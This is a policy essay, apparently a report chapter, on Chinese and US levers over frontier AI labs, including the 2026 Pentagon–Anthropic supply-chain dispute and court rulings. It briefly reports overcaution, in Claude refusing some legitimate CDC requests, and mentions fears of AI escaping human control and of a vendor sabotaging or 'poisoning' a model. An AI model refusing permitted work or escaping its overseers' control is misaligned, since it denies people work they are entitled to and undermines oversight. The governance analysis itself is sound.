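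The October export proposals are the closest China has come to a binding rule about catastrophic misuse. The draft would ban exporting technology for AI that writes and alters malicious software. The commerce ministry's spokesperson said one reason was to keep AI under human control (央视新闻, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026).

The exemptions suggest that officials had other priorities too. Foreigners could still use a restricted model through an app, a website or a connection to their own software. Labs that want to publish a model openly would get a licence almost automatically, even though nobody can recall a model's weights once other people have copied them. A government concerned mainly with catastrophe would probably have restricted these two routes first. The rules do more to keep Chinese technology in Chinese ownership while Chinese companies keep winning users abroad. They may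 still become stricter. AsiaOne repeats a Reuters report from July that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models.

### Could Beijing order safety?

On a hopeful reading of this record, China could impose a safety goal faster than any democracy. Its rules for generative AI took effect less than nine months after the release of ChatGPT and led to a test with numerical pass marks that every public chatbot must meet. The export registration began on the day the ministries announced it. A lab is unlikely to delay a safety order in court, and the state could back the order with computing power, money and licences. The Cairo Review expects that in a crisis Beijing would begin with tighter licensing, compulsory access to models and control over who gets computing power, well before considering a takeover.

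AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) describes planned standards that could be a step toward directing AI companies the state does not own. The standards would cover AI systems from development onward and address the danger of AI escaping human control, but the government has given no timetable.

The less hopeful reading is that companies serve the goals on which officials are judged. A local official can report new data centres, sales of Chinese chips and the number of firms using AI much more easily than an accident that did not happen. Superiors will notice the same day if a chatbot insults the party leadership, but a lab's poor preparation for a dangerous model may stay hidden for years. South Korea's export targets worked partly because the government badly wanted exports. But Chinese policymakers seem less worried about a catastrophe and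 largely see AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

The two readings are compatible, because the first is about what the state could do and the second is about what its officials have reasons to do. So far the evidence for the second is stronger. Officials have been able to block releases since 2023, and they have used that power mainly to control models' output. The DeepSeek episode also shows that a state with this much influence can ask for something the country's best engineers cannot yet deliver.

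Beijing could change what it requires of AI companies without a new kind of power. It could add questions about biological weapons and cyberattacks to the release test, with a pass mark as strict as the one for political content. Inspecting models that labs use internally, which the present registration system does not cover, would be harder. But a model could escape its developers' control before anyone applies to release it.

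## What can the US government give a frontier lab or withhold from it?

Congress has not passed a law like China's registration rule for chatbots, so a president who wants to influence a frontier lab has to rely on powers over contracts, exports, land, credit and foreign investment. Congress created most of these powers for other purposes. Some matter little to a company like Anthropic, while a few could seriously harm it.

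### A prediction from 2024

*Soft nationalization* (Cheng and Katzke, 2024), from the research group Convergence Analysis, predicted that Washington would gradually gain control of frontier AI by combining many such powers as its security concerns grew. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had recently forecast a single government project like the one that built the atomic bomb. Cheng and Katzke thought this was possible but unlikely. They expected officials to fear that a takeover would end the competition that had put American AI ahead. Microsoft, Google and Meta were also each worth more than $1 trillion, and their AI labs were closely tied to the rest of their businesses. Cheng and Katzke also thought lighter controls would probably be enough to protect national security.

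The argument about size is weaker for Anthropic and OpenAI, because a government could take them over without separating them from a search engine or an office software business. Cheng and Katzke also assume that officials see AI largely as an economic and military asset. Officials who thought a lab was about to lose control of a superintelligent system would worry much less about its shareholders. So far, though, the prediction has held up. In an interview on 28 September 2026, President Trump ruled out nationalising the labs (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

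Cheng and Katzke list 13 groups of levers the government could use on AI labs, which they describe without recommending. Each group ranges from light measures to heavy ones. For example, a lab might first have to tell the government who its main customers are, and eventually have to sell only through a government agency. Controls on computing power could begin with reports on who owns large clusters and end with officials deciding who may use them. Many of the heavier options, such as licences for training a model, would probably need a new law.

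### Powers the president already has

The table shows the main levers that exist now.

| Lever | What a lab could gain or lose | Legal basis | Use on AI companies | Is a new law necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research support | Scientific data, supercomputers, some money | Yearly budgets, the Genesis Mission order of 2025 | Agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Only for more money |
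| Procurement | Sales and reputation | Procurement and supply chain laws | Contracts since 2025, and a ban on Anthropic in 2026 | No |
| Land, power and permits | Earlier data centres | Federal land, energy and environmental laws | Offers of federal sites | Yes, to override most state and local decisions |
| Loans and guarantees | Cheaper capital | Energy Department loan programmes | Indirect, through power companies | Probably, for large loans to labs |
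| Export licences | Foreign customers and data centres | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Nvidia, AMD and Anthropic | No |
| Defense Production Act | Compulsory orders, loans, duties to report | The act itself, from 1950 | Reporting duty from 2023 to 2025, threat in 2026 | Congress must periodically renew most of it |

Research support is probably the least useful of these to a rich lab. Under the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025, the Energy Department is connecting the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data to AI models. Within a month, 24 organisations had signed agreements to take part. A frontier lab can rent computing power elsewhere, but it can't easily get the data from decades of government experiments.

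Federal contracts bring in little money by the labs' standards. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. Soon afterwards OpenAI and Anthropic offered their chatbots to federal agencies for a dollar. They presumably wanted access and reputation more than revenue.

A contract can also set conditions for the model itself. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that met his standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. A president could use the same method to require labs that want to sell to the government to protect their model weights better.

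A lab that the government excludes can lose more than its federal sales. If the government designates a company a supply chain risk, contractors may have to stop using its products in their government work. Axios (2026) reports that the Pentagon gave Anthropic this designation, and that the Commerce Department separately imposed sweeping export controls on the company.

The federal government has also offered AI companies land. In January 2025 President Biden ordered officials to find federal sites for AI data centres and to ask bidders how they would keep those centres secure. Trump revoked the order six months later and issued his own, which speeds up permits for large data centres but leaves out the security terms. The Energy Department has since chosen four sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee. Washington has less influence over data centres on private land, because states and local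 authorities approve most of the construction and usually regulate the utilities that supply the power.

Federal loans have so far helped the labs only indirectly. In November 2025 the Energy Department lent $1 billion to the power company Constellation to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, whose electricity Microsoft will buy. Any conditions on that loan bind the power company, not Microsoft's AI business. That month OpenAI's finance chief suggested the government might guarantee the borrowing behind new data centres. Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, replied that there would be no federal bailout for AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not want guarantees.

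Export controls are a stronger lever, partly because the 2018 act shields most licensing decisions from ordinary court review. TechRepublic's *US Government Secures 10% Stake in Intel in an Unprecedented Deal* reports that Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government a percentage of their AI chip sales in China. This is legally doubtful, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the act forbids fees for licences, but companies that need the licences have little reason to sue. A lab that wants to build a data centre in the Gulf also depends on the officials who grant licences, because it needs American chips there.

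Export controls may work better as a threat against one lab than as a way to contain the technology. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the United States cannot stop frontier AI from spreading by restricting exports.

The Defense Production Act lets the president make a company fill government orders before others. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a frontier lab, but the risk of prison might deter its directors. The government can also use the act to lend money and collect information. In 2023, Biden used the power to collect information to make labs report large training runs and the results of safety tests. Trump cancelled the requirement in January 2025.

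Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic in early 2026, according to Claw Times, which summarises an article in The Atlantic. Lawyers disagree about whether the government could use the act to force a lab to make a product the lab does not already sell, such as a model without its usual safeguards. The act would also be an awkward way to delay a release, because Congress wrote it to speed up the production of defence goods.

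### Two precedents for public shareholdings

A shareholding could give the government a more permanent say than a contract, but only if the shares carry the right powers. Intel and US Steel, the two best-known recent examples, are almost opposites.

In August 2025 the government agreed to buy 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. It had already awarded Intel all of that money, mostly under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories. Under the terms Intel published, the government gets no board seat or special access to information, and it must vote with Intel's board, with limited exceptions.

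In the agreement that increased its stake in Intel, the government gave up some of its existing influence over the company. The agreement cancelled two conditions of an earlier $2.2 billion grant: the government's right to recover the money in some circumstances and its right to share in profits.

The agreement does discourage Intel from selling control of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, though it doesn't forbid the sale. If Intel's share of the business falls below 51 per cent within five years, the government can buy another 5 per cent of Intel at $20 a share. By May 2026, the government's original stake was worth more than $50 billion, according to Malay Mail (2026), which implies a price of about $115 a share. At that price, the government would gain roughly $20 billion at the other shareholders' expense.

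A similar clause could penalise a frontier lab for releasing a model before outside testers had finished testing it. It would need a trigger that both sides could verify, as they can verify who owns a foundry.

The government's golden share in US Steel has no financial value but carries more control. The government received it as part of the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel in June 2025. It lets the government appoint one independent director and veto several decisions, including closing plants, moving the headquarters and transferring jobs abroad. These rights have no end date. In September 2025 US Steel announced it would close its steelworks in Granite City, Illinois, where 800 people worked. The government vetoed the closure, and the company complied.

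The legal basis is section 721 of the Defense Production Act, which lets a committee of officials review foreign acquisitions and set conditions for approving them. *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, a 2026 Harvard Law Review article, describes this legal basis as solid. Courts cannot review the president's finding that an acquisition threatens national security, although a company can still argue that the government violated its constitutional rights.

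The article also argues that a golden share is better than a fixed list of prohibitions, because the company can try to persuade the government not to use its veto. A golden share would also suit an agreement with a frontier lab, because the government could veto the release of a new model over a danger that nobody had foreseen when the lab made the agreement.

Section 721 applies only when a foreign investor is involved, so the government cannot use it to demand a golden share from a lab that has none. But labs do seek foreign money. Sina's *阿联酋投资者将成OpenAI最大投资方，主权基金入场* reported in November 2026 that investors from the United Arab Emirates would probably be the largest backers of OpenAI's next funding round. Officials can review even a small foreign stake if it comes with a board seat or access to sensitive technology. A lab that took foreign state money to avoid the government's conditions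 might therefore give the government a legal way to impose them, unless the foreign investors accepted a purely passive role.

### Proposals for a stake in the labs

On 5 June 2026 Trump said the government might take direct stakes in AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026). He spoke mainly about sharing the wealth. People in the industry who liked the idea had discussed stakes of 1 to 5 per cent, according to Axios (2026). Even a 2 per cent stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion (Axios, *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom*, 2026).

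In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the government 5 per cent of the company. According to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026), Altman's idea was that each leading AI company would give up a similar share. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary and said a deal would probably need an act of Congress. The government was able to take its Intel stake without a new one because it had CHIPS Act money to exchange for shares.

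OpenAI presented the offer as a way for the public to benefit from AI, but some investors thought it was mainly meant to please the administration. At the time, the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could widely release its most powerful models. CFR's *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* says Altman may also have wanted government contracts.

Five per cent of OpenAI's ordinary shares would give the government very little control. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints the company's directors, so even a much larger ordinary shareholder could not choose the board. To influence decisions about safety, the government would have to negotiate a separate veto or a seat.

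PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a government stake in the company. Anthropic has supported the general idea of spreading AI wealth, including through a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund), but it has not publicly offered the government any of its own shares.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to take much more. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would give it half of every company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI services, computing, data centres or advanced robotics, through a one-time tax payable in newly issued shares. A company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million to a public fund. Whenever it later issued shares to investors or employees, it would have to give the fund an equal number,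 so the private owners would bear all the dilution.

A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and choose as many directors as those shares allowed. With exactly half the votes, it could block any proposal that needed a majority but could not pass one alone. The bill would also take half of each class of share, which matters at a company like Anthropic, where a trust holds special shares that can elect most of the directors. Shareholders could not sue the fund's directors for putting public safety ahead of profit.

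This would give the government far more influence over safety than the Intel deal or OpenAI's offer. But another clause forbids the commission from voting in ways that coordinate the conduct of competing companies. The commission could press one lab to delay a release, but asking all of them to delay together might break the law, even though a joint delay would hurt each lab less.

Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would start at $7 trillion and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year. Columbia Gorge News reports that critics warn the tax would push AI companies overseas. The bill would still treat a company that moves abroad on paper as American if its former owners keep most of it, or if its managers stay in the United States and it still does substantial business there. It could not stop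 researchers from leaving to start a new company in another country.

| Holding | Size | Votes | Vetoes | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 9.9% | Cast with the board | None, but a penalty for giving up control of the foundry | In force |
| US Steel golden share | No financial stake | One director | Closures, relocation, moving jobs abroad and others | In force |
| OpenAI's offer | 5% | No agreed terms | No agreed terms | No deal |
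| Sanders bill | 50% of each class | Half, plus directors | Any proposal that needs a majority | In committee |

Trump has not committed to any of the proposals for AI companies. Stan reports that when he was asked in September why the government did not take shares in the labs as it had in Intel, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that." Sanders introduced his bill on 18 June 2026, and BillTrack50 (2026), a legislation tracker, records no step beyond its referral to committee that day. If Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends in January 2027, Sanders will have to reintroduce it.

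### What would a month's delay cost Anthropic?

These levers could get a lab to adopt safety measures only if the support at stake and the expected penalty together at least equal the cost of complying. This participation condition is S + pL ≥ C, where S is the support, pL the expected penalty and C the cost. Comparing Anthropic's Pentagon contract with the cost of delaying a new model by one month is a useful test.

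The Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. In February 2026 Anthropic raised $30 billion from private investors, 150 times the contract's maximum value. It put its annual revenue at $14 billion, based on recent sales, so the contract would provide at most 0.7 per cent of that each year.

Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, so the February figure is too low for late 2026. The estimates below assume revenue of $50 billion a year, or about $4.2 billion a month. They also assume that half of any extra revenue would go to running the models.

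| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed effect of the delay | Anthropic loses a tenth of one month's sales | A year in which sales double starts a month late |
| Lost sales | $0.4 billion | $3.9 billion |
| Cost of the delay, C | $0.2 billion | $2 billion |

In the low estimate, most customers keep using the existing models while they wait. In the high estimate, all growth depends on the new model, so a one-month delay adds a month at today's sales of $4.2 billion but pushes the best month, worth $8.1 billion, out of the year. That lowers the year's sales by $3.9 billion. Neither estimate includes customers who switch to a competitor during the delay and never return.

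On the same assumption about running costs, the whole Pentagon contract would be worth $100 million to Anthropic. That is half the low estimate of what the delay would cost at the company's assumed current size, and a twentieth of the high estimate. At February's revenue, the delay would have cost between about $60 million and $550 million, so the contract could have covered the cost at the low end of that range.

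Other levers could be worth much more. The amounts below are illustrations, and each depends on the assumptions beside it.

| Lever | Assumptions | Value or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon contract | $200 million in sales, half left after costs | $0.1 billion |
| Subsidised loan | $10 billion for ten years, two percentage points below the market rate | $2 billion |
| Faster power connection | $30 billion of chips, with a five-year life, start work six months sooner | $3 billion |
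| Loss of government contractors as customers | A tenth of all sales for a year, half left after costs | $2.5 billion |
| Ban on foreign sales | Two-fifths of all sales for six months, half left after costs | $5 billion |

The loan is worth only the interest it saves Anthropic, which would have to repay the $10 billion. Similarly, a government that buys shares at the market price gives a lab almost nothing that private investors would not. The government would have much to bargain with only if it overpaid or invested when nobody else would.

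Suppose the cost of delay is $2 billion and the government threatens to withdraw the Pentagon contract and ban foreign sales. Anthropic would comply if it thought the chance of the ban was at least 38 per cent. If the government instead threatened to drive away its contractor customers, the chance would have to be at least 76 per cent. If the cost of delay were $0.2 billion, the low estimate, a chance of 2 to 4 per cent would be enough.

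It would be much harder to get a lab to accept a longer delay. Under the high estimate, a six-month delay would cost the lab about $8.6 billion, more than it would lose from a six-month ban on foreign sales, even if the ban were certain. The government would have to combine the threat of a ban with the subsidised loan and the faster power connection. It could also reduce the lab's cost by making every American lab wait.

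A ban on foreign sales would also hurt the government, because foreign customers might turn to Chinese models. A lab could reasonably doubt that a president who wants American AI to lead the world would keep such a ban in place for six months. An offer of electricity or cheap credit would not raise that doubt, and the lab would have no need to challenge it in court.

### How much do the labs need the state?

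The rich frontier labs depend far less on public money than the German and South Korean companies did. The Reich lent IG Farben about half the cost of its first large rubber plant, and South Korea's policy loans carried interest rates about five percentage points below those of ordinary loans. To offer Anthropic something similar on its $30 billion funding round, Washington would have had to lend it $15 billion at five points below the market rate. That would have saved Anthropic $750 million a year in interest, more than seven times the most the Pentagon contract could pay in a year.

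Unlike German companies in the 1930s, American labs can easily sell shares to private investors, borrow, or seek funding abroad. Google needs federal money even less. Its parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, so a contract worth $100 million a year would increase it by about 0.025 per cent.

This could change if investors lost confidence in AI. A lab that had committed to huge data centres and could no longer raise money might accept conditions it would refuse today. Italy's government acquired much of the country's industry in a similar crisis. A president who wanted to attach safety conditions to a rescue should write them in advance.

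Labs depend more on chips and electricity than on public money. They rent much of their computing power from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a government that controlled the chip supply could pressure a lab without lending it money. The strongest of Cheng and Katzke's options for computing power would give American officials the kind of influence that Schacht's agencies had over German factories.

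The Defense Production Act might provide a legal basis for rationing chips. It allows the president to control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, but only after finding that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet defence needs without serious disruption. AI chips might qualify in a shortage. The case would be harder to make for a president who mainly wanted labs to slow down, because wanting fewer chips in use is not evidence that the military lacks them.

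## What happens when a lab refuses?

In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop two limits on the military use of its AI, and Anthropic refused. The government then tried to cut the company off from every federal agency and military contractor. Two federal courts have since disagreed about how much of this was legal. The dispute is the clearest test so far of how much pressure the US government can put on a frontier lab.

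### Two exceptions

The Pentagon had been satisfied with Claude, Anthropic's model, which defence and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. The company had received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Its terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Neither side disputed these facts by the time Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

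In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform, officials asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions. The company agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the request general policy in a memorandum requiring an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses over the winter with Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons on its own, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

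Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them, and he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it. On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

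President Trump acted before the deadline. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February he ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing six months for departments that depended on it. A little over an hour later Hegseth ordered the supply chain designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company. The ban on contractors was potentially the most damaging measure because, as Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) point out in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System*, Amazon and Google, which supply Anthropic's computing power, are both major Pentagon contractors.

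OpenAI announced its own contract for classified work the next day. It said the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, which sounds much like what Anthropic had wanted. But Endrias and Rozenshtein note that the published wording may tie these limits to existing law and Pentagon policy, which the government can change. If so, the two companies differed more over whether a supplier could set limits beyond those in law than over what the military should do with AI.

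The Pentagon kept negotiating with Anthropic after Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei a revised draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The two sides did not reach a deal, and Anthropic sued on 9 March.

### What each side feared

Michael set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if it thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its limits. He said the company had proposed in December that officials call it in real time whenever they needed an exception. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises media reports in the court record that link this to the January raid that captured Venezuela's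 president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

The Pentagon's position rests on a serious principle, that elected leaders should decide how the military fights, within the law. Thayer (2026) argues for it in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of its product.

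Anthropic replied that it had no such control. Its two limits were contract terms, which it had no technical means of enforcing. Once a model was running on Pentagon systems, the company could not alter it, shut it down or see what users asked it. To change the model, it had to supply a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before using. By the summer the government's lawyers had stopped relying on the risk of interference during an operation and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version.

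That fear has some basis, because labs train their models to avoid certain tasks, and testers cannot be sure of finding every case in which a model will refuse. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some legitimate requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem. But the same could happen with any lab's models, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other AI of this kind. The remaining difference was that officials said they no longer trusted Anthropic, partly because it had argued with them in public.

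### One designation fell and one stood

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two separate laws, so the company had to sue in two courts.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a Pentagon procurement law dating from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product |
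| First ruling | 26 March: Lin blocked the designation | 8 April: the D.C. Circuit left it in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Next step | The government was expected to appeal | Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

The March injunction in California also covered Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but Lin (2026) expressly left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude and change suppliers. The three appeals judges in Washington were more worried about interfering with the military. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* (2026) quotes their order, which weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the Pentagon's AI purchases during an active conflict.

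In August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim, without a trial. The government conceded that no law had allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from doing any business with the company. Lin found the designation unlawful too, because section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The Pentagon had also broken its own rules, which required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. The assessment came instead from Michael, who was negotiating the contract.

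A week later Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026). The designation under the 2018 law was still in force, so the announcement did not defy the court, though it appeared to.

The D.C. Circuit upheld that second designation on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the 2018 law covers anyone who might manipulate a product so that it stops performing its function, whatever their motive. Bot Mutiny quotes his statement that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Katsas accepted that Anthropic might have no remote off switch, but noted that the Pentagon would need new versions of Claude, which Anthropic would train.

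Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that "manipulate" appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage", so it should mean something deceptive and subversive. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words point to a different kind of threat. The majority's reading seems too broad. Every lab shapes its models through training, so a defence secretary could use the same reasoning to exclude any lab that turned down a contract term.

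The two courts could both be right about the designations, because the laws define the risk differently. But they conflict over free speech. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit majority found that the government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the majority, since it concerned the contract and came two days before Amodei's public refusal. But newspapers were already covering the dispute when Hegseth issued it, and Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason its risk level had risen. A contract dispute also cannot explain why the housing finance agency had to stop using Claude.

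Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The full court had not announced a decision by 20 November. That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) judged that the court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

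For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it. Under Lin's ruling, those contractors can still use Claude for other work, and civilian agencies can use it too. Endrias and Rozenshtein predicted in March that the designation would not survive in court. They were right about section 3252, the law they thought Hegseth had used, but not about the 2018 law.

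### What the refusal cost Anthropic

Anthropic told the California court that the measures would together cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be ten times the maximum value of its Pentagon contract. The government did not rebut Anthropic's forecast, but the company was seeking an injunction, and the forecast assumes that all the measures take effect.

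The losses Anthropic could document were smaller. Before the injunction, one partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and some investors had similar concerns. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions in lost business and damaged its reputation ahead of its planned stock market listing.

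The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had risen during the spring. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had been protecting the company since March. Her reasoning is fair for the wider measures, but the designation under the 2018 law stayed in force throughout, so the growth suggests that Anthropic can survive if it loses only the Pentagon's business.

The pressure does not seem to have changed Anthropic's terms. The company had given up most of its restrictions in the earlier negotiations, when the Pentagon was offering a wider deployment of Claude. After the threats began, it kept the last two, at least publicly. It continued to help the government in other ways. In April it briefed officials on Mythos, a new model with strong hacking abilities, and gave national security customers free help in securing critical software. According to news reports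 that month, the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon, had begun using the model.

The participation condition from earlier, S + pL ≥ C, does not explain the refusal well if C includes only money. Anthropic said its two limits had never affected a government mission, so dropping them would have cost it very little in sales or engineering. The expected penalty, pL, ran to billions of dollars if the company thought the threats were at all likely to succeed. Most of C must have been the company's principles and its reputation among staff and customers. Anthropic told the court that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had created it. A government can raise its offer to cover a commercial loss, but perhaps no sum would persuade a company to give up what it regards as its purpose.

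### What the law allows a government to demand

Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether it would have worked. The regulations under the act generally let a supplier reject a government order if the buyer will not accept the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the order is for a product the supplier does not offer. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of its regular terms. The government could have replied that it wanted the model it already had, with two sentences removed from the contract. The government would have found it harder to order Anthropic to train a new model with different behaviour, because that is much closer to ordering a product the company does not make.

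The First Amendment also limits how the government can use its spending. The government can choose its suppliers, but it cannot drop one as punishment for criticism. In Lin's court, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for that response. The government then had to prove that it would have acted the same way without the speech. A president who wants to press a lab lawfully therefore has good reason to do it quietly. Trump called Anthropic "radical left" and "woke" in a post, and Hegseth accused it of "arrogance" in another, which helped Lin infer their motive.

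Lin rejected a separate claim that Trump had exceeded his presidential powers, because Anthropic had not shown that he lacked the authority to tell agencies to stop using a product. So a similar order might be legal if a president gave it for a better reason.

Courts also limit the conditions the government can attach to a benefit, even one it has no duty to provide. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that groups receiving federal money to fight HIV abroad had to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The court held that Congress may define the programme it is paying for but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside it. By that reasoning, the government could require a lab to run safety tests on models the lab develops with public money, but probably could not require the lab's executives to endorse the government's views on AI risk. Conditions between these two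 are harder to judge, partly because the courts have not settled how far training a model counts as speech.

Before the government labels an American company a security risk, it normally has to give the company notice and a chance to respond. Lin found that the Pentagon had given Anthropic neither and had shown no emergency that would excuse this. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that the matter was urgent. It also thought the omission was harmless, because the Pentagon sent Anthropic its evidence on 19 March, considered the company's reply and rejected its appeal in June. If that view stands, the government can exclude a lab and hear its objections three months later.

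To seize a lab's property, the government would need legal authority and would have to pay. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation for lawful seizures, and independent courts decide the amount, whereas no independent court did so for Junkers. This protection probably extends to model weights, since the Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can be property. But in the same case, the court held that Monsanto, a chemical company, had no claim over data it had submitted to get a pesticide approved if it already knew how the government might use them. Congress might similarly avoid paying for access to a model's weights by making that access a condition of a licence to release the model.

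None of this compensates a company for lost sales. Exclusion is a convenient form of pressure partly because the government takes no property when it stops buying from a supplier and tells its contractors to do the same.

### The NSA's request

A milder case began in December 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had used their models to find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, and had told the government what they found. The New York Times reported that the NSA then asked both companies to pause this research and to limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The Times mentioned no threat or payment.

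The two companies replied publicly on 5 December in the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate danger to the public. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

The labs publicly accepted the easier half of what the NSA wanted, which was to keep dangerous results secret. Secrecy demands little of them and protects them from blame, while stopping the research could put them behind competitors. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser also argued against slowing down, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. When a request carries no money or penalty, a lab can be expected to do only what it was nearly willing to do anyway. After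 the events of the spring, however, Anthropic could hardly assume that refusing a security agency would have no consequences.

The request is also closer to a safety goal than anything Hegseth demanded, because it asked the labs to slow down work that could help attackers. It is too early to tell whether the labs will do more in private than they have announced.

### What protected Anthropic

The courts did the most to protect Anthropic. Judge Lin issued her injunction 17 days after the company sued, before most of its customers had decided whether to leave. German steelmakers had no such protection from the courts when Göring threatened them with the sabotage laws.

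Anthropic could also do without the Pentagon's business, because it had private investors and many other customers. The government still wanted its products. In April, while the Pentagon was defending the designation in court, senior White House officials were discussing with Amodei how to work together on Mythos. A lab with a weaker model or less money would have found it much harder to hold out for six months.

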